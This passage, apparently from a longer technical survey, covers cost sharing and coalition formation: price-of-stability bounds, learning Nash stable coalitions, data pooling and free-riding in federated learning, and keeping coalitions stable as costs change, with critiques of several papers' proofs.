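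The loss here comes from splitting the price of the link without considering the agents' alternatives. A Shapley split of c(S), the lowest bill for each group S, would account for the private links and never charge an agent more than its private link costs. All four would then have a reason to stay, and the total would be 12.1. However, the operator would need to know what the private links cost, and agents could misreport this.

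When links work in both directions, agents have more ways to share, and the limits improve. *An H(n/2) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (2014) lowers the limit for ten agents from 2.93 to 2.28. When all agents need to reach the same destination, *An O(log n / log log n) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (2008) shows that the ratio grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of agents. With two agents and a common source, the exact limit is 4/3.

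A link's cost may also depend on who uses it. For this case, *Sharing Non-Anonymous Costs of Multiple Resources Optimally* (2014) proves three limits on the price of stability under the Shapley value. The limit is still H(n) if an agent adds less to the cost of a larger group than to the cost of a smaller group inside it, the same condition as in a convex game. It rises to n if agents add more to larger groups, as they do under congestion, and to n × H(n) if costs follow neither pattern.

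All these bounds concern the best equilibrium, and agents may end up in a much worse one. Suppose three agents share a server that costs 29 while an identical one is available for 10. Each pays 9⅔, but an agent that switched alone would pay 10. They therefore stay, although switching together would lower each payment to 3⅓. With n agents, the worst equilibrium can cost up to n times the minimum.

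### When groups can move together

If agents can move together, the server at 29 loses all its users. Group moves make bad outcomes less likely to last. Suppose members split bills equally, adding members never lowers a bill, and no group wants to leave the current partition. In any coalition S of k agents from the cheapest partition, at least one member must currently pay no more than c(S)/k, or all k would gain by forming S. For the same reason, at least one of the other k − 1 members must pay no more than c(S)/(k − 1), and so on down to the last agent. Adding these limits shows that the members of S currently pay at most H(k) × c(S) in total.

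Epstein, Feldman and Mansour found a similar limit for the network game, where an arrangement that no group wants to leave costs at most about log n times the minimum. Some networks have no such arrangement, so agents that can move together may never settle.

Chau and Elbassioni limit coalitions to K members, so the grand coalition may not be allowed. Their log K upper bound for equal and proportional splits, given in the first section, also holds under certain conditions when members pay according to their use of the facilities. For the egalitarian split and for Nash bargaining, they prove only a weaker bound of about √K × log K. Because this is an upper bound, it doesn't show that these rules lead to higher costs than an equal split.

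### Measuring how far learning agents are from stability

So far the agents have known what they would pay in each group. Agents that have to learn this will sometimes choose badly, and Nash regret measures how badly. It is the sum, over all rounds, of the most that any single agent could have gained in that round by changing its choice while the others kept theirs.

Suppose A, B and D split costs by the Shapley value and start alone. A could save 2 by joining B, which is the largest gain available. In the second round, A and B are together, and D could save 1 by joining them. In the third round, all three are together and none can gain by leaving. The Nash regret after three rounds is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3.

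Agents may choose their groups at random, with learned probabilities. An agent's gain from switching groups is then the difference in its expected savings, calculated before anyone knows where the others will go. If no agent can gain more than ε by switching, the agents' probabilities are ε-approximately Nash stable. When Nash regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average gain per round approaches zero. At least one round must then be close to stable, although agents that see only their own coalition may not know which one.

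Saar Cohen and Noa Agmon first studied a version of this problem in which a central learner chooses partitions to minimise the agents' total dissatisfaction. In *Online Learning of Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, they proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient learner can guarantee to stay within a constant factor of the best fixed partition. Their later papers aim for Nash stability instead, which doesn't require minimising the total.

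### One observation per round

In *Decentralized Online Learning by Selfish Agents in Coalition Formation*, Cohen and Agmon let each of n agents choose one of n rooms, and agents in the same room form a coalition. The agents receive bandit feedback, meaning each one sees who is in its room and its own total payoff, but not how much of that payoff comes from each partner.

Each pair of agents must have an average value between −1 and 1 that is the same for both, and an agent's payoff must be the sum of its values with everyone in its room. A cost-sharing game fits this form if every group saves the sum of what its pairs save, and each pair divides its saving equally. Each agent's total share is then its Shapley value. A, B and D fit because A and B save 4, A and D save 1, B and D save 1, and all three together save 6. Dividing all the amounts by 2 brings the shares into the required range.

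In such a game, selfish moves also lower the total bill. An agent that gains 1 by moving also raises its partners' combined savings by 1, so the total saving rises by 2. The potential is therefore half the total saving. Cohen and Agmon omit the factor of one half, but *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* includes it and gives a full proof.

Many ordinary bills do not have this form. Suppose A, B and C can rent a server for a fee of 4 plus 2 per user. Each pair would save 4 by sharing, so the three pairs' savings add up to 12. But all three sharing save only 8, because they avoid two rental fees, not three. The form fits better when each shared item is useful to exactly two agents, such as a dataset that only A and B need. If no pair has a negative value, however, joining everyone else is always a best choice, and agents have little to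 learn. The problem is more interesting when some pairs of agents can't share a group without interfering with each other.

Cohen and Agmon's algorithm, D1S-FW, starts each agent with arbitrary probabilities for the rooms. Every round then has four steps:

1. Each agent draws a room from its probabilities, sees its partners and receives one payoff.
2. It uses linear regression to estimate how much each room is worth. Regression can separate the partners' values because different combinations of partners produce different payoffs.
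3. It combines this estimate with earlier ones to reduce the noise.
4. It finds the room with the highest estimated value and shifts a fraction η of its probability there. It also mixes in a small fraction ρ of a strategy designed to produce informative observations.

Shifting probability towards the best room is a Frank–Wolfe update, named after a method for maximising a function over a restricted set. The update always produces valid probabilities, so the agent avoids a computationally demanding correction after each step. With T = 10,000 and η = 1/√T, the agent moves 1 per cent of the probability per round.

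The stated theorem limits Nash regret to

O(n⁴√T + n⁴ log(nT/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. This means that about n⁸/ε² rounds are enough for an ε-approximately Nash stable result. Ten agents with ε = 0.1 would need 10 billion rounds, times a constant. Cohen and Agmon describe the bounds as optimal apart from logarithmic factors, citing general lower bounds, but they give no lower bound that grows with the number of agents in this way.

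The proof sketch does not clearly support even this result. It bounds each estimate's error by an amount proportional to 1/ρ, and the theorem sets ρ = 1/T. The sum of these bounds over T rounds grows at least as fast as T², not √T. The averaging in the third step doesn't help much, because the settings give earlier errors a weight of only 1/T. Cohen and Agmon leave the full proof to a supplement, which would have to use a tighter argument.

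The algorithm may also need more information than the agents have. An agent can estimate the value of a room it did not enter only if it knows who was there or how likely each agent was to go there. The printed formula uses the occupants of the other rooms, but agents observe only who is in their own room. Cohen and Agmon report no experiments that could show how the method performs in practice.

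### Pooling observations

Agents can learn faster if they share what they observe. An earlier paper, *Online Learning of Coalition Structures by Selfish Agents* (Cohen and Agmon, 2025), has all agents report their choices and payoffs to a common platform. Its algorithm, UCB-NS, adds a bonus to each estimated payoff. The bonus shrinks as observations accumulate, which favors groups that few agents have tried. The platform then searches for a partition that is approximately Nash stable under these optimistic estimates, repeatedly moving the agent with the most to gain until no agent can gain more than ε by moving.

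They consider both bandit feedback and semi-bandit feedback, in which an agent sees how much each partner contributed to its payoff. The table gives the main term of each stated bound, without constants or logarithms.

| Algorithm | What the agents observe | Nash regret | Rounds for ten agents, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1S-FW | own group and total payoff | n⁴√T | 10 billion |
| UCB-NS, bandit | everyone's groups and total payoffs | n³√T | 100 million |
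| UCB-NS, semi-bandit | everyone's groups and payoffs from each partner | n^1.5 √T | 100,000 |

On these figures, seeing each partner's contribution helps more than pooling the totals. The semi-bandit result is also better supported, because both members of a pair have the same average and bonus. The estimated game therefore keeps the symmetric form, and the platform's search is guaranteed to end.

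With bandit feedback, each agent keeps its own average for each coalition, which may differ from the other agents' averages. When one agent moves, the estimates that apply to its old and new partners can change by unrelated amounts. The paper's proof counts only the change for the agent that moves, so it does not establish that a potential exists. The bound also has no term for the number of possible coalitions, although each agent keeps separate records for each one, or 512 coalitions per agent when there are ten agents.

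### Does UCB-NE work without coordination?

In *Online Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Planning in Repeated Hedonic Skill Games*, Valizadeh and Telikani apply a similar method, UCB-NE, to agents with different skills. The agents do not know which skills the others have or which skills a task needs. When a group completes a task, the rule divides the task's value equally among the required skills, then divides each skill's share equally among the members who have that skill.

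Suppose a task worth 12 requires skills a and b. One agent has only a, one has both, and one has only b. If all three work together, they receive 3, 6 and 3, respectively. The Shapley value would give them 2, 8 and 2, because the agent with both skills could do the task alone.

Agents using UCB-NE would have to exchange their estimates and current choices or send them to a coordinator, although Valizadeh and Telikani describe it as fully decentralised, with no communication or central coordination. The procedure that chooses the next groups takes every agent's estimates and current choice as input, compares the agents' possible gains, and moves only the agent with the largest gain.

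The printed formula for the estimates can also be read as averaging what an agent has earned in a room, regardless of who else was there. Each agent could then choose its best room without coordination. But a room's average is a poor guide to its value when the occupants keep changing, and Valizadeh and Telikani's error bound holds only if each room has a fixed average payoff. The method can therefore avoid coordination only by ignoring who is in each group.

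The convergence proof also wrongly assumes that when one agent moves, the other agents' payoffs stay the same, so the total rises by the mover's gain. Suppose the only agents are one with skill a and one with both skills. Alone, they earn 0 and 12. If the first joins the second, they earn 3 and 9. The second then leaves to earn 12 again, and the first follows. This cycle repeats forever, with each mover gaining 3 while the total stays at 12. It would be stable for both agents to choose between two rooms at random, but the procedure always assigns the moving agent to a specific room.

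Valizadeh and Telikani tested the method on simulated robot tasks. With five agents, three skills and two tasks, UCB-NE had lower average regret over 500 rounds than two standard learning methods, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy. Thompson sampling draws from an agent's beliefs and acts on the draw. Epsilon-greedy usually makes the choice that looks best but occasionally tries another at random. With ten tasks, regret was lowest when the confidence parameter δ was 0.1, while total payoff was highest at 0.8. Regret rose as the number of agents increased from 5 to 50, and Valizadeh and Telikani suggest that larger systems may need better coordination.

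### Learning from old records

If trying new groups is too expensive, an operator can use past records instead. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* requires data that cover what could happen when a single agent moves, as described earlier. To show why, it constructs two games with six agents and two rooms. The records include only cases with 2, 4 or 5 agents in the first room. One game is stable when that room holds 2 or 6 agents, and the other when it holds 5. The games look identical in the records, so no method can tell them apart, even with unlimited data. Whatever grouping a method recommends, some agent in one of the games could gain at least ½ by moving. A similar construction for bandit feedback shows that some agent could gain at least 1/20.

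The experiments used 5 to 25 agents and 100 to 30,000 records. When past choices were random, the estimated gain from moving fell quickly at first and then more slowly as records were added. When only one agent's choices varied, the algorithm did not get close to Nash stability, however many records it had.

The theory explains this pattern but gives no useful guarantee at this scale. With 30,000 semi-bandit records, five agents, five possible groups, a coverage coefficient of 3 and a 1 per cent risk of error, the bound on an agent's possible gain is about 2,000. Payoffs in that setting range from −20 to 20, so no agent could gain more than 40 anyway. The evidence that random data gives good results therefore comes from the experiments.

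### What approximate Nash stability is worth

Cohen and Agmon point out that their online problem has a trivial solution. If every agent picks a room uniformly at random, all rooms have the same expected payoff, so no agent can gain by choosing differently. The agents are exactly Nash stable and have zero Nash regret from the first round, without learning anything.

If A, B and D each choose among three rooms at random, each pair meets a third of the time. They save 2 on average out of a possible 6, so their average bill is 25 instead of 21. Cohen and Agmon dismiss this solution because it ignores the agents' preferences, and their algorithm is meant to find more meaningful ones. But their theorem limits only Nash regret, which is already zero under random choice, so it does not guarantee that learning will lower the bill. UCB-NS avoids this particular solution because its search assigns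 each agent to a definite room.

When agents choose at random, the guarantee is also weaker for the groups that form. Before the draw, no agent expects to gain by changing how it chooses, but the draw may leave A, B and D in separate rooms when each would be better off with the others. An agent that can move after seeing where everyone went then has a reason to do so.

Under the Shapley value, D gains only 1 by joining A and B, so if ε is 1 or more, an algorithm can leave D outside and the result still counts as approximately stable, although the total bill is 23 instead of 21. An operator should set ε well below the smallest saving that would justify a move, but the number of rounds in the bounds grows with 1/ε², so reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 makes it a hundred times larger.

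Even when a grouping is exactly Nash stable, several agents may gain by leaving together. In the first section's example with T = 13 and equal splits, any two members of the grand coalition would gain this way, yet the coalition has zero Nash regret in every round. An operator that tracks only Nash regret would miss this incentive.

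## Pooling data to share the cost of learning

So far the agents have had to learn what a joint purchase costs, but learning can itself be expensive. An agent with little data predicts poorly and can either pay for more data or use what other agents have learned. Research on this choice mostly concerns federated learning, in which several parties, such as hospitals, train models on their own data and combine the models without exchanging the data.

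Agents can't transfer accuracy to one another the way they can transfer money. Unless someone adds payments, an agent can only choose its group and must accept the error that the group's model makes on the agent's data. Pooling is then a hedonic game in which agents compare groups by the error they would get rather than the amount they would pay.

### When pooling lowers error

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, derive exact expected errors for a simple task. Each agent estimates an average of its own, such as the typical length of its jobs. It has n samples, and the noise in each sample has variance m on average. The agents' true averages also differ, with variance s. Members of a coalition combine their estimates, weighted by their numbers of samples. If coalition C has N samples in total, agent j's expected squared error is

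err_j(C) = m/N + s · [Σ n_i² + (N − n_j)²] / N²

where the sum is over the other members of C. The first term is noise, which shrinks as the pool grows. The second is bias, which comes from using data about agents whose true averages differ from j's.

Two agents with n samples each have an error of m/n when they learn alone. If they pool their data, N = 2n and the bracket is n² + n² = 2n², half of N², so each agent's error is m/(2n) + s/2. Pooling reduces each agent's error only if s/2 < m/(2n), or n < m/s. With m = 10 and s = 1, the threshold is 10 samples per agent. Pooling cuts the error from 2 to 1.5 for two agents with 5 samples each, but raises it from 0.4 to 0.7 if they have 25 each.

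The threshold is the same for larger groups. With k equal agents, the error is s + (m/n − s)/k, so each new member helps everyone if n is below m/s and hurts everyone if n is above it. The only core stable partition is the grand coalition below the threshold and all agents staying alone above it. An agent can apply this test without knowing anyone's true average, but it needs a rough idea of m/s. It can learn about m from its own data but not about s, so it cannot work out whether pooling is worthwhile from that data alone.

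### Agents with different amounts of data

In another of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, A and B have 5 samples each and C has 25, again with m = 10 and s = 1.

| Error of | All apart | A with B, C alone | B with C, A alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 samples) | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.55 |
| B (5 samples) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.72 | 1.55 |
| C (25 samples) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

C would most like to pair with one of the small agents. But C's data would dominate the joint estimate, so each small agent prefers the other as a partner. The only stable partition is {A, B}, {C}, whether agents move one at a time with their new partners' consent or move in groups.

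Donahue and Kleinberg prove that an individually stable partition always exists when agents come in only two sizes, one below the threshold and one above it. They also give an efficient way to find one. A group of agents may still gain by leaving such a partition together.

Customised models make pooling more attractive. Suppose three agents have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300. If each agent can mix the group's model with its own, the small agents have an error of 0.280 in the grand coalition and 0.333 alone. None of them would leave by itself, but the three could leave together and reduce their error to 0.278. If each agent can instead choose a separate weight for every other member's model, the small agents' error in the grand coalition falls to 0.269. The grand coalition is then best for everyone, because an agent can always give an unhelpful model a weight of zero.

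### How much stability can cost

*Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) compares stable partitions with the one that minimises total error, weighting each agent's error by its number of samples. A simple procedure finds the error-minimising partition by adding agents to one group, from the smallest dataset to the largest, and stopping at the first agent that would do better alone.

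When three agents hold 1, 8 and 15 samples, the procedure groups the first two and leaves the third alone, for a total error of 21.78. This arrangement does not last, because the agent with one sample can cut its error from 2.69 to 2.38 by joining the agent with 15, which accepts because its error falls from 0.667 to 0.633. This leaves the agent with 8 samples alone and raises the total error to 21.88, about 0.4 per cent above the minimum.

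Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the total error of an individually stable partition is never more than nine times the minimum. The proof compares an agent's largest possible error in a stable partition with its smallest possible error in any partition:

- In a stable partition, no agent has an error above m/n, because it could get that alone.
- An agent with at least (m + s)/(2s) samples can never get below half of m/n, so its ratio is at most 2.
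- An agent with fewer samples can never get below s, which keeps its ratio at 9 or less if it has at least m/(9s) samples.
- For agents with even less data, either their partners have enough data to keep the ratio below 9, or stability forces all such agents into a single group.

Nine is an upper limit, and the example is far below it. By contrast, an operator who always pools everyone or never pools anyone can do arbitrarily badly. If a hundred agents have 1,000 samples each, with m = 10 and s = 1, pooling them all raises each agent's error from 0.01 to 0.99.

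### Free-riding on other agents' data

The agents in these models have a fixed amount of data and share it at no cost. In *One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021), each agent instead decides how many samples to collect. Each wants to reach its accuracy target while collecting as few samples as possible. A set of contributions is a stable equilibrium if every agent reaches its target and no agent could cut its own contribution and still reach it.

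Such equilibria can be wasteful. Suppose one central agent has data useful to a hundred others, and each of the others has data useful only to itself and the central agent. Every agent needs one unit of information. It gets one unit from each sample it collects and a tenth of a unit from each useful sample that another agent collects. The fewest samples that would meet everyone's needs is ten, all collected by the central agent. But the central agent needs only one unit, so it would collect fewer, and the others would have to collect their own. In the only equilibrium, each of the hundred collects one sample and the central agent collects none, for a total of 100 samples instead of ten.

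Blum and colleagues use this kind of construction to show that, with k agents, even the best equilibrium can cost about √k times the minimum. If agents could pay each other, all 101 could split the cost of the ten samples equally, and no group could do better on its own.

Sometimes no equilibrium exists. In one case, three agents form a circle, and each agent's sample also gives the next agent everything it needs. One sample serves only two agents, so at least two agents must collect. But one of any two contributors comes directly after the other and already gets what it needs from that agent's sample. It can therefore stop collecting, which leaves the third agent without what it needs.

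Blum and colleagues also tested free-riding among four agents that trained a model to recognise handwritten characters, each aiming for 70 per cent accuracy. With federated averaging, the standard method, all agents contribute at the same rate. A randomly chosen agent that used only a quarter of its data still had a 94 per cent chance of reaching its target within ten passes through the data. No agent could reach the target alone with half its data or less, so the free-rider depended on the others. Another method, MW-FED, which shifts the burden of contributing to agents that have not yet reached their targets, reduced the free-rider's chance to 45 per cent.

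If only the total amount of data matters, one agent can end up collecting all of it while the others free-ride. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022) proves this for agents that all receive the same model. The agent with the lowest collection cost collects as much as it would have alone, and the others contribute nothing. Agents may also withdraw one after another. In an example from *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021), the agent with the most data gains nothing from collaboration and leaves. The next agent could have gained only from the one that left, so it leaves too, and this continues until no agents collaborate.

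Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, show how much waste free-riding can cause when agents have different kinds of data. In one example, Alice and Bob must both learn to classify two kinds of case. Alice sees the first kind 98 per cent of the time, and Bob sees the second kind 98 per cent of the time. If each contributes one sample, they have a 96 per cent chance of covering both kinds. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs about 149 samples to be 95 per cent sure of seeing both. Both outcomes are equilibria. In the second, Alice cannot collect fewer samples and still be 95 per cent sure, and Bob has no reason to collect any. Procaccia et al. also prove that in other cases even the best equilibrium can require arbitrarily many times more samples than cooperation.

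### Paying agents to join the right group

Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, adds a coordinator that earns money from the models and pays the agents. The coordinator gives each pair of agents a value, which may be negative and is the same for both agents. It then sets payments so that each agent's net gain is the sum of its values with its partners. As in Cohen and Agmon's room-choice games, this symmetry provides a potential function, so improving moves end at a Nash stable partition. But here the coordinator creates the symmetry through payments, so the underlying benefits need not be symmetric. The payments must also not make the coordinator lose money on any coalition.

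Hasan tested the method on five image-classification problems with four agents each, training every possible coalition 25 times. When members split a coalition's surplus equally, three of the five problems had no Nash stable partition, and the agents kept moving in cycles. With the pairwise payments, the agents always reached the partition with the highest estimated value, in at most four moves.

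In three of the problems, though, the best partition left all four agents separate, and in the other two it contained just one pair. Separate training came within 3 per cent of the best value on average, while pooling all four agents' data fell 26 per cent short. The experiment is therefore better evidence about avoiding harmful pooling than about sustaining useful pooling. When Hasan reduced the value of accuracy to a fifth of its original level, two problems no longer met the method's entry condition, and in the other three, requiring stability lowered the value by up to 22.5 per cent of the best.

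The coordinator also has to learn which agents belong together. Measuring how much each pair improved on validation data gave the right sign for 27 of 30 pair values. Comparing the direction of the agents' training updates gave the right sign for only 18, and every mistake made incompatible agents look compatible. The number of coalitions to train roughly doubles with each added agent, so results for four agents do not show that the method is practical for large groups.

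### When agents can misstate their data

Donahue and Kleinberg assume that everyone knows how many samples each agent has. If agents report the number themselves, an agent can gain by lying. Suppose A and B have 5 samples each, with m = 10 and s = 1, and A claims to have 10. The shared model then gives A's estimate two thirds of the weight. A's error falls from 1.5 to 1.33, while B's rises from 1.5 to 2, the same as B would get alone. If B believes A's claim, it expects an error of 1.56, so it has no reason to object.

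This motive disappears if agents can choose their own weights. A and B can then report honestly, and each can give its own estimate two thirds of the weight in its model, so both have an error of 1.33. However, an agent that pays to collect data could still save money by supplying poor data to the others.

Procaccia and colleagues consider agents that can misreport which kinds of data they have. A planner uses the reports to decide how many samples each agent must contribute, then reimburses each agent for exactly what its samples cost. Agents therefore have no reason to lie, since a false report saves an agent nothing and could leave it short of its accuracy target.

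Under this solution, whoever funds the reimbursements bears the whole cost of the data. The planner also cannot efficiently find the cheapest set of contributions in every case, so the rule uses an approximation whose cost is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. The model assumes that every sample is genuine and correctly labelled, so the group is not protected from fabricated samples even when agents truthfully report their type of data.

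*Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) proposes rewarding agents through a scoring function instead of directly through the shared model's accuracy, and claims that this prevents free-riding. Part of its argument relies on the existence of a Nash equilibrium, but that doesn't rule out free-riding, which can itself be an equilibrium, as it is for Alice and Bob.

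### Dividing the cost of exploration

Agents may also need to try options that turn out to be bad. When they share results, one agent's failed trial saves the others from repeating it. Similarly, an agent that explores new partners can help those that wait. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies how a central decision maker should divide these trials between groups.

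In the simplest example, group A can use options 1 and 2, and group B can use options 1 and 3. Suppose option 2 earns 0.1 more than option 1, and option 3 earns 0.2 more. The decision maker has to try option 1 to learn that it is worse, and a smaller difference takes more trials to detect. Over a long run, A alone needs about 200 · log t trials of option 1 in t rounds, and B alone needs about 50 · log t. If they share results, 200 · log t trials are enough for both. The table gives the resulting losses in multiples of log t.

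| Arrangement | Loss to A | Loss to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each explores alone | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A does all the trials | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 17.5 | 5 | 22.5 |
| A does all the trials and B pays A 5 | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Total loss is lowest when A does all the trials, because A loses 0.1 on each one and B would lose 0.2. But A then gains nothing from sharing. Baek and Farias prove that under every policy that minimises total loss in the long run, the group whose best option is worst, here A, does no better than it would alone.

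A standard learning algorithm produces this outcome without anyone intending it. The algorithm chooses the option with the highest optimistic estimate, and the estimate for option 1 rises slowly while nobody tries it. Once that estimate passes the value of option 2, A tries option 1 and the estimate falls again, so it almost never gets high enough for B to try option 1.

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the groups' gains over exploring alone. In the example, B does one eighth of the trials, so A gains 2.5 and B gains 5, for a total saving of 7.5 instead of 10. Baek and Farias prove that with G groups, the solution keeps a fraction of the largest possible saving that is at least proportional to 1/√G. Their algorithm, PF-UCB, reaches this division in the long run by estimating each group's fair share of the trials and assigning more to groups that have done too few. In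 their test on data about doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for patients of different races and ages, the approach spread the benefits of shared learning more evenly but slightly increased total loss.

Baek and Farias do not use payments, but the last row of the table shows that payments could improve on their solution. B loses 5 either way, while A's loss falls from 17.5 to 15 because the group that loses less per trial does them all. With three or more groups, neither a fair division of trials nor a set of payments is necessarily stable. The Nash bargaining solution measures each group's gain only against what it could achieve alone, so two groups might still gain by leaving and sharing results with each other.

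## Keeping a coalition together as costs change

Most of the splits described so far are stable only if costs are fixed or vary around a fixed average. But a supplier can change its prices, a member can leave, and a forecast can be wrong. Agents that accepted a split in one round may then do better by leaving in the next.

### A bill that alternates

Suppose A, B and C still pay 6 each alone and any two pay 8 together, but the bill for all three alternates between 11 and 12.5. The average bill of 11.75 is below the limit of 12, so the average costs have a core, but the core is empty in every round that costs 12.5. The table shows what A and B pay under equal splits.

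| | Cheap round | Expensive round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill for all three | 11 | 12.5 | 11.75 |
| A and B pay if they stay | 7⅓ | 8⅓ | 7⅚ |
| A and B pay as a pair | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Their gain from leaving | −⅔ | ⅓ | −⅙ |

If A and B can return whenever they like, they leave in every expensive round and come back in every cheap one. Their average payment falls from 3.92 to 3.83 each, while C's rises from 3.92 to 4.83. C loses far more than A and B gain together, so the average total rises from 11.75 to 12.5.

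If the break is permanent, A and B have to weigh the gain now against later losses. Let γ again be the agents' discount factor. Leaving in an expensive round is worth

⅓ − ⅔γ + ⅓γ² − ⅔γ³ + … = (⅓ − ⅔γ) / (1 − γ²)

This is negative when γ is above 0.5, so agents that are patient enough stay. Shutting A and B out for only the next cheap round gives the same threshold, because each pair of rounds repeats the same trade-off. But C would pay 6 in that round instead of 3⅔, which gives it a reason to let them back in early, so the threat works better if the operator enforces it.

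Whether A and B stay in the coalition depends on the pattern of cost changes as well as the average cost. If each round is equally likely to be cheap or expensive, an expensive round may be followed by another, and A and B stay only if γ is above ⅔. If expensive and cheap rounds come in alternating runs of ten, γ must be above about 0.93 for them to stay at the start of an expensive run.

### Reserves and binding contracts

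A reserve fund can keep even impatient agents together. If each agent pays 3 11/12 in every round, the fund takes in 0.75 in a cheap round and pays out 0.75 in an expensive one. Each pair then pays 7 5/6 in every round and never gains by leaving.

The fund must receive its first payment before an expensive round, or the operator must lend it 0.75. Agents that leave must also forfeit their share of the balance. If A and B could withdraw two thirds of the balance (0.5), leaving in an expensive round would cost them only 7.5, and they would gain ⅓, the same as without a fund.

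Random bills are harder to cover. If cheap and expensive rounds are equally likely and the agents pay only the average, the fund's balance rises and falls at random, and a fund of any size eventually runs out. The agents can make this unlikely by paying 12 in total, so that the balance rises by 1 in a cheap round and falls by 0.5 in an expensive one. A fund that starts with 5 then has about a 0.5 per cent chance of ever running out. But each pair now pays 8, the same as it would pay alone, so it no longer gains anything by staying.

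A binding contract can replace the fund. A penalty of ⅓ for any pair that leaves in an expensive round cancels what the pair would gain by leaving. Agents should sign before a cheap round, when every pair gains immediately. Before an expensive round, agents with a discount factor below 0.5 would refuse to sign.

Contracts can also bind agents to an agreement based on a bad forecast. If the expensive bill turns out to be 13.5, the average rises to 12.25, and some pair would pay less on its own over the life of the contract. The grand coalition still has the lowest total cost for the three agents, so enforcing the contract saves money overall but leaves that pair worse off.

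Uncertainty can give agents a reason to cooperate. Smyrnakis, Bauso and Tembine (2019), in *Game-theoretic learning and allocations in robust dynamic coalitional games*, consider managers who order goods before they know demand and pay penalties for ordering too much or too little. Their expected profit falls in proportion to the standard deviation of demand. Managers who order together can use one manager's surplus to cover another's shortage. For three managers whose demand is independent and has the same standard deviation, joint ordering cuts the expected loss from forecast errors by about 42 per cent, but it doesn't reduce this loss if their demand always rises and falls together.

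### Correcting shares with running accounts

A coordinator can also correct the shares as bills come in. It tracks how much each group has paid compared with what the group would have paid on its own. *Dynamic Coalitional TU Games* describes earlier processes of this kind, in which a central designer repeatedly allocates rewards according to each coalition's accumulated excess.

Smyrnakis and colleagues note that Lehrer analysed one such allocation process with Blackwell's approachability theorem. Under this theorem, a decision maker can steer several running averages into a target region at once if, roughly, it always has a choice whose expected result pushes them back towards that region. Here the averages are the groups' overcharges, and the target is that no group is overcharged on average.

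Under one rule that meets this condition, the coordinator sees after each round what every group would have paid on its own. It scores each agent by adding up the average overcharges of all the overcharged groups that include that agent. It then charges the entire next bill to the agent with the lowest score.

Suppose the fund keeps the total at 11.75 a round, and A pays all of it first. A is now overcharged, both alone and in its pairs with B and C, so it has the highest score. B and C are tied, and the coordinator charges B. After two rounds, the pair A and B is the only overcharged group, so C pays next. After three rounds, each agent has paid 11.75 once, or 3.92 a round on average, which is in the core of the average game. More generally, if costs come from a fixed distribution whose average game has a core, the average overcharges shrink towards zero at least as fast as 1/√t, where t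 is the number of rounds.

This rule shows that a coalition can be stable on average but not in a given round. In every round, one agent pays nearly twice what it would pay alone, and it stays only if it trusts the coordinator to charge the others later.

Smyrnakis and colleagues adjust payments more gradually. Their controller observes the accumulated excess of every coalition, including noise, and applies the rule

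u = −sat(Kx)

where x lists the excesses, K is a fixed matrix that converts them into payment adjustments, and "sat" cuts off any adjustment that exceeds a set limit. The excesses change continuously as payments, coalition values and random noise change.

They derive conditions on K that a designer can check in advance. When these conditions hold, the mean squared distance between the excesses and a target region around zero stays bounded. The excesses converge to this region with probability one if the noise fades as they approach it. They also converge if the noise is bounded.

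Smyrnakis and colleagues infer from the first result that the solution lies in an ε-core, where no group can gain more than ε by leaving. This inference is too strong, because a bounded mean square makes large deviations rare but doesn't rule them out. A group may still sometimes have a substantial reason to leave. In their simulation of four electricity producers, every coalition's excess stayed non-negative, and its variance settled below 1.

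### Bargaining while estimates change

Agents without a coordinator can correct one another's proposals. In *Dynamic Coalitional TU Games*, each agent proposes a split for the whole group, as described earlier, and updates it by

x_i(t+1) = P_i[Σ_j a_ij(t) x_j(t)]

where x_j(t) is agent j's proposal and a_ij(t) is the weight that agent i gives it. Agent i sees only the proposals of agents it is currently in contact with. P_i replaces the weighted average with the nearest split that overcharges none of the groups containing agent i, according to the latest bills.

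Suppose T is 11. A proposes that A, B and C pay (1, 5, 5), and B proposes (5, 1, 5). Both agents give the two proposals equal weight, so the average is (3, 3, 5). If every pair could buy for 8, both agents would accept this average. If A and C could buy for 7.5 in this round, A would change its proposal to (2.75, 3.5, 4.75). B doesn't belong to that pair, so it would propose the average.

The convergence proof starts from any split that would be acceptable in every round. Averaging cannot increase the proposals' total distance from this split, and each correction reduces it. The corrections must therefore shrink towards zero, and continued contact between agents brings the proposals together. The contacts may change over time, but within every block of Q rounds they must link all the agents at least indirectly. Each agent's proposal must also receive the same total weight.

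The proposals then converge with probability one to the robust core, if it is not empty and the worst case keeps recurring. In the worst case, every group gets its lowest possible bill at the same time.

When the robust core is empty, agents can check proposals against the average of all bills so far, and they reach the expected core with probability one if the averages converge and that core is full-dimensional. In one simulated case, three players share 10. Alone, one could earn between 4 and 9, another between 0 and 5, and the third nothing. No split gives the first two their combined maximum of 14, so the robust core is empty. On average, though, those two could earn only 9 in total, which leaves the expected core non-empty.

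These rounds are only bargaining steps, and the agents divide the money once, after they agree. The process deals with estimates that change during a negotiation, but it does not show that agents will stay if the bills change after they start paying.

Both results also require the grand coalition's saving to be constant. When T alternates between 11 and 12.5, no single split adds up to both bills, so the proposals have no fixed target. The reserve fund solves this by holding the total at 11.75, though the pairs' bills can still vary. Requiring a constant saving excludes many ordinary cases, including the paper's own example of retailers sharing a delivery truck, where the total saving varies with demand.

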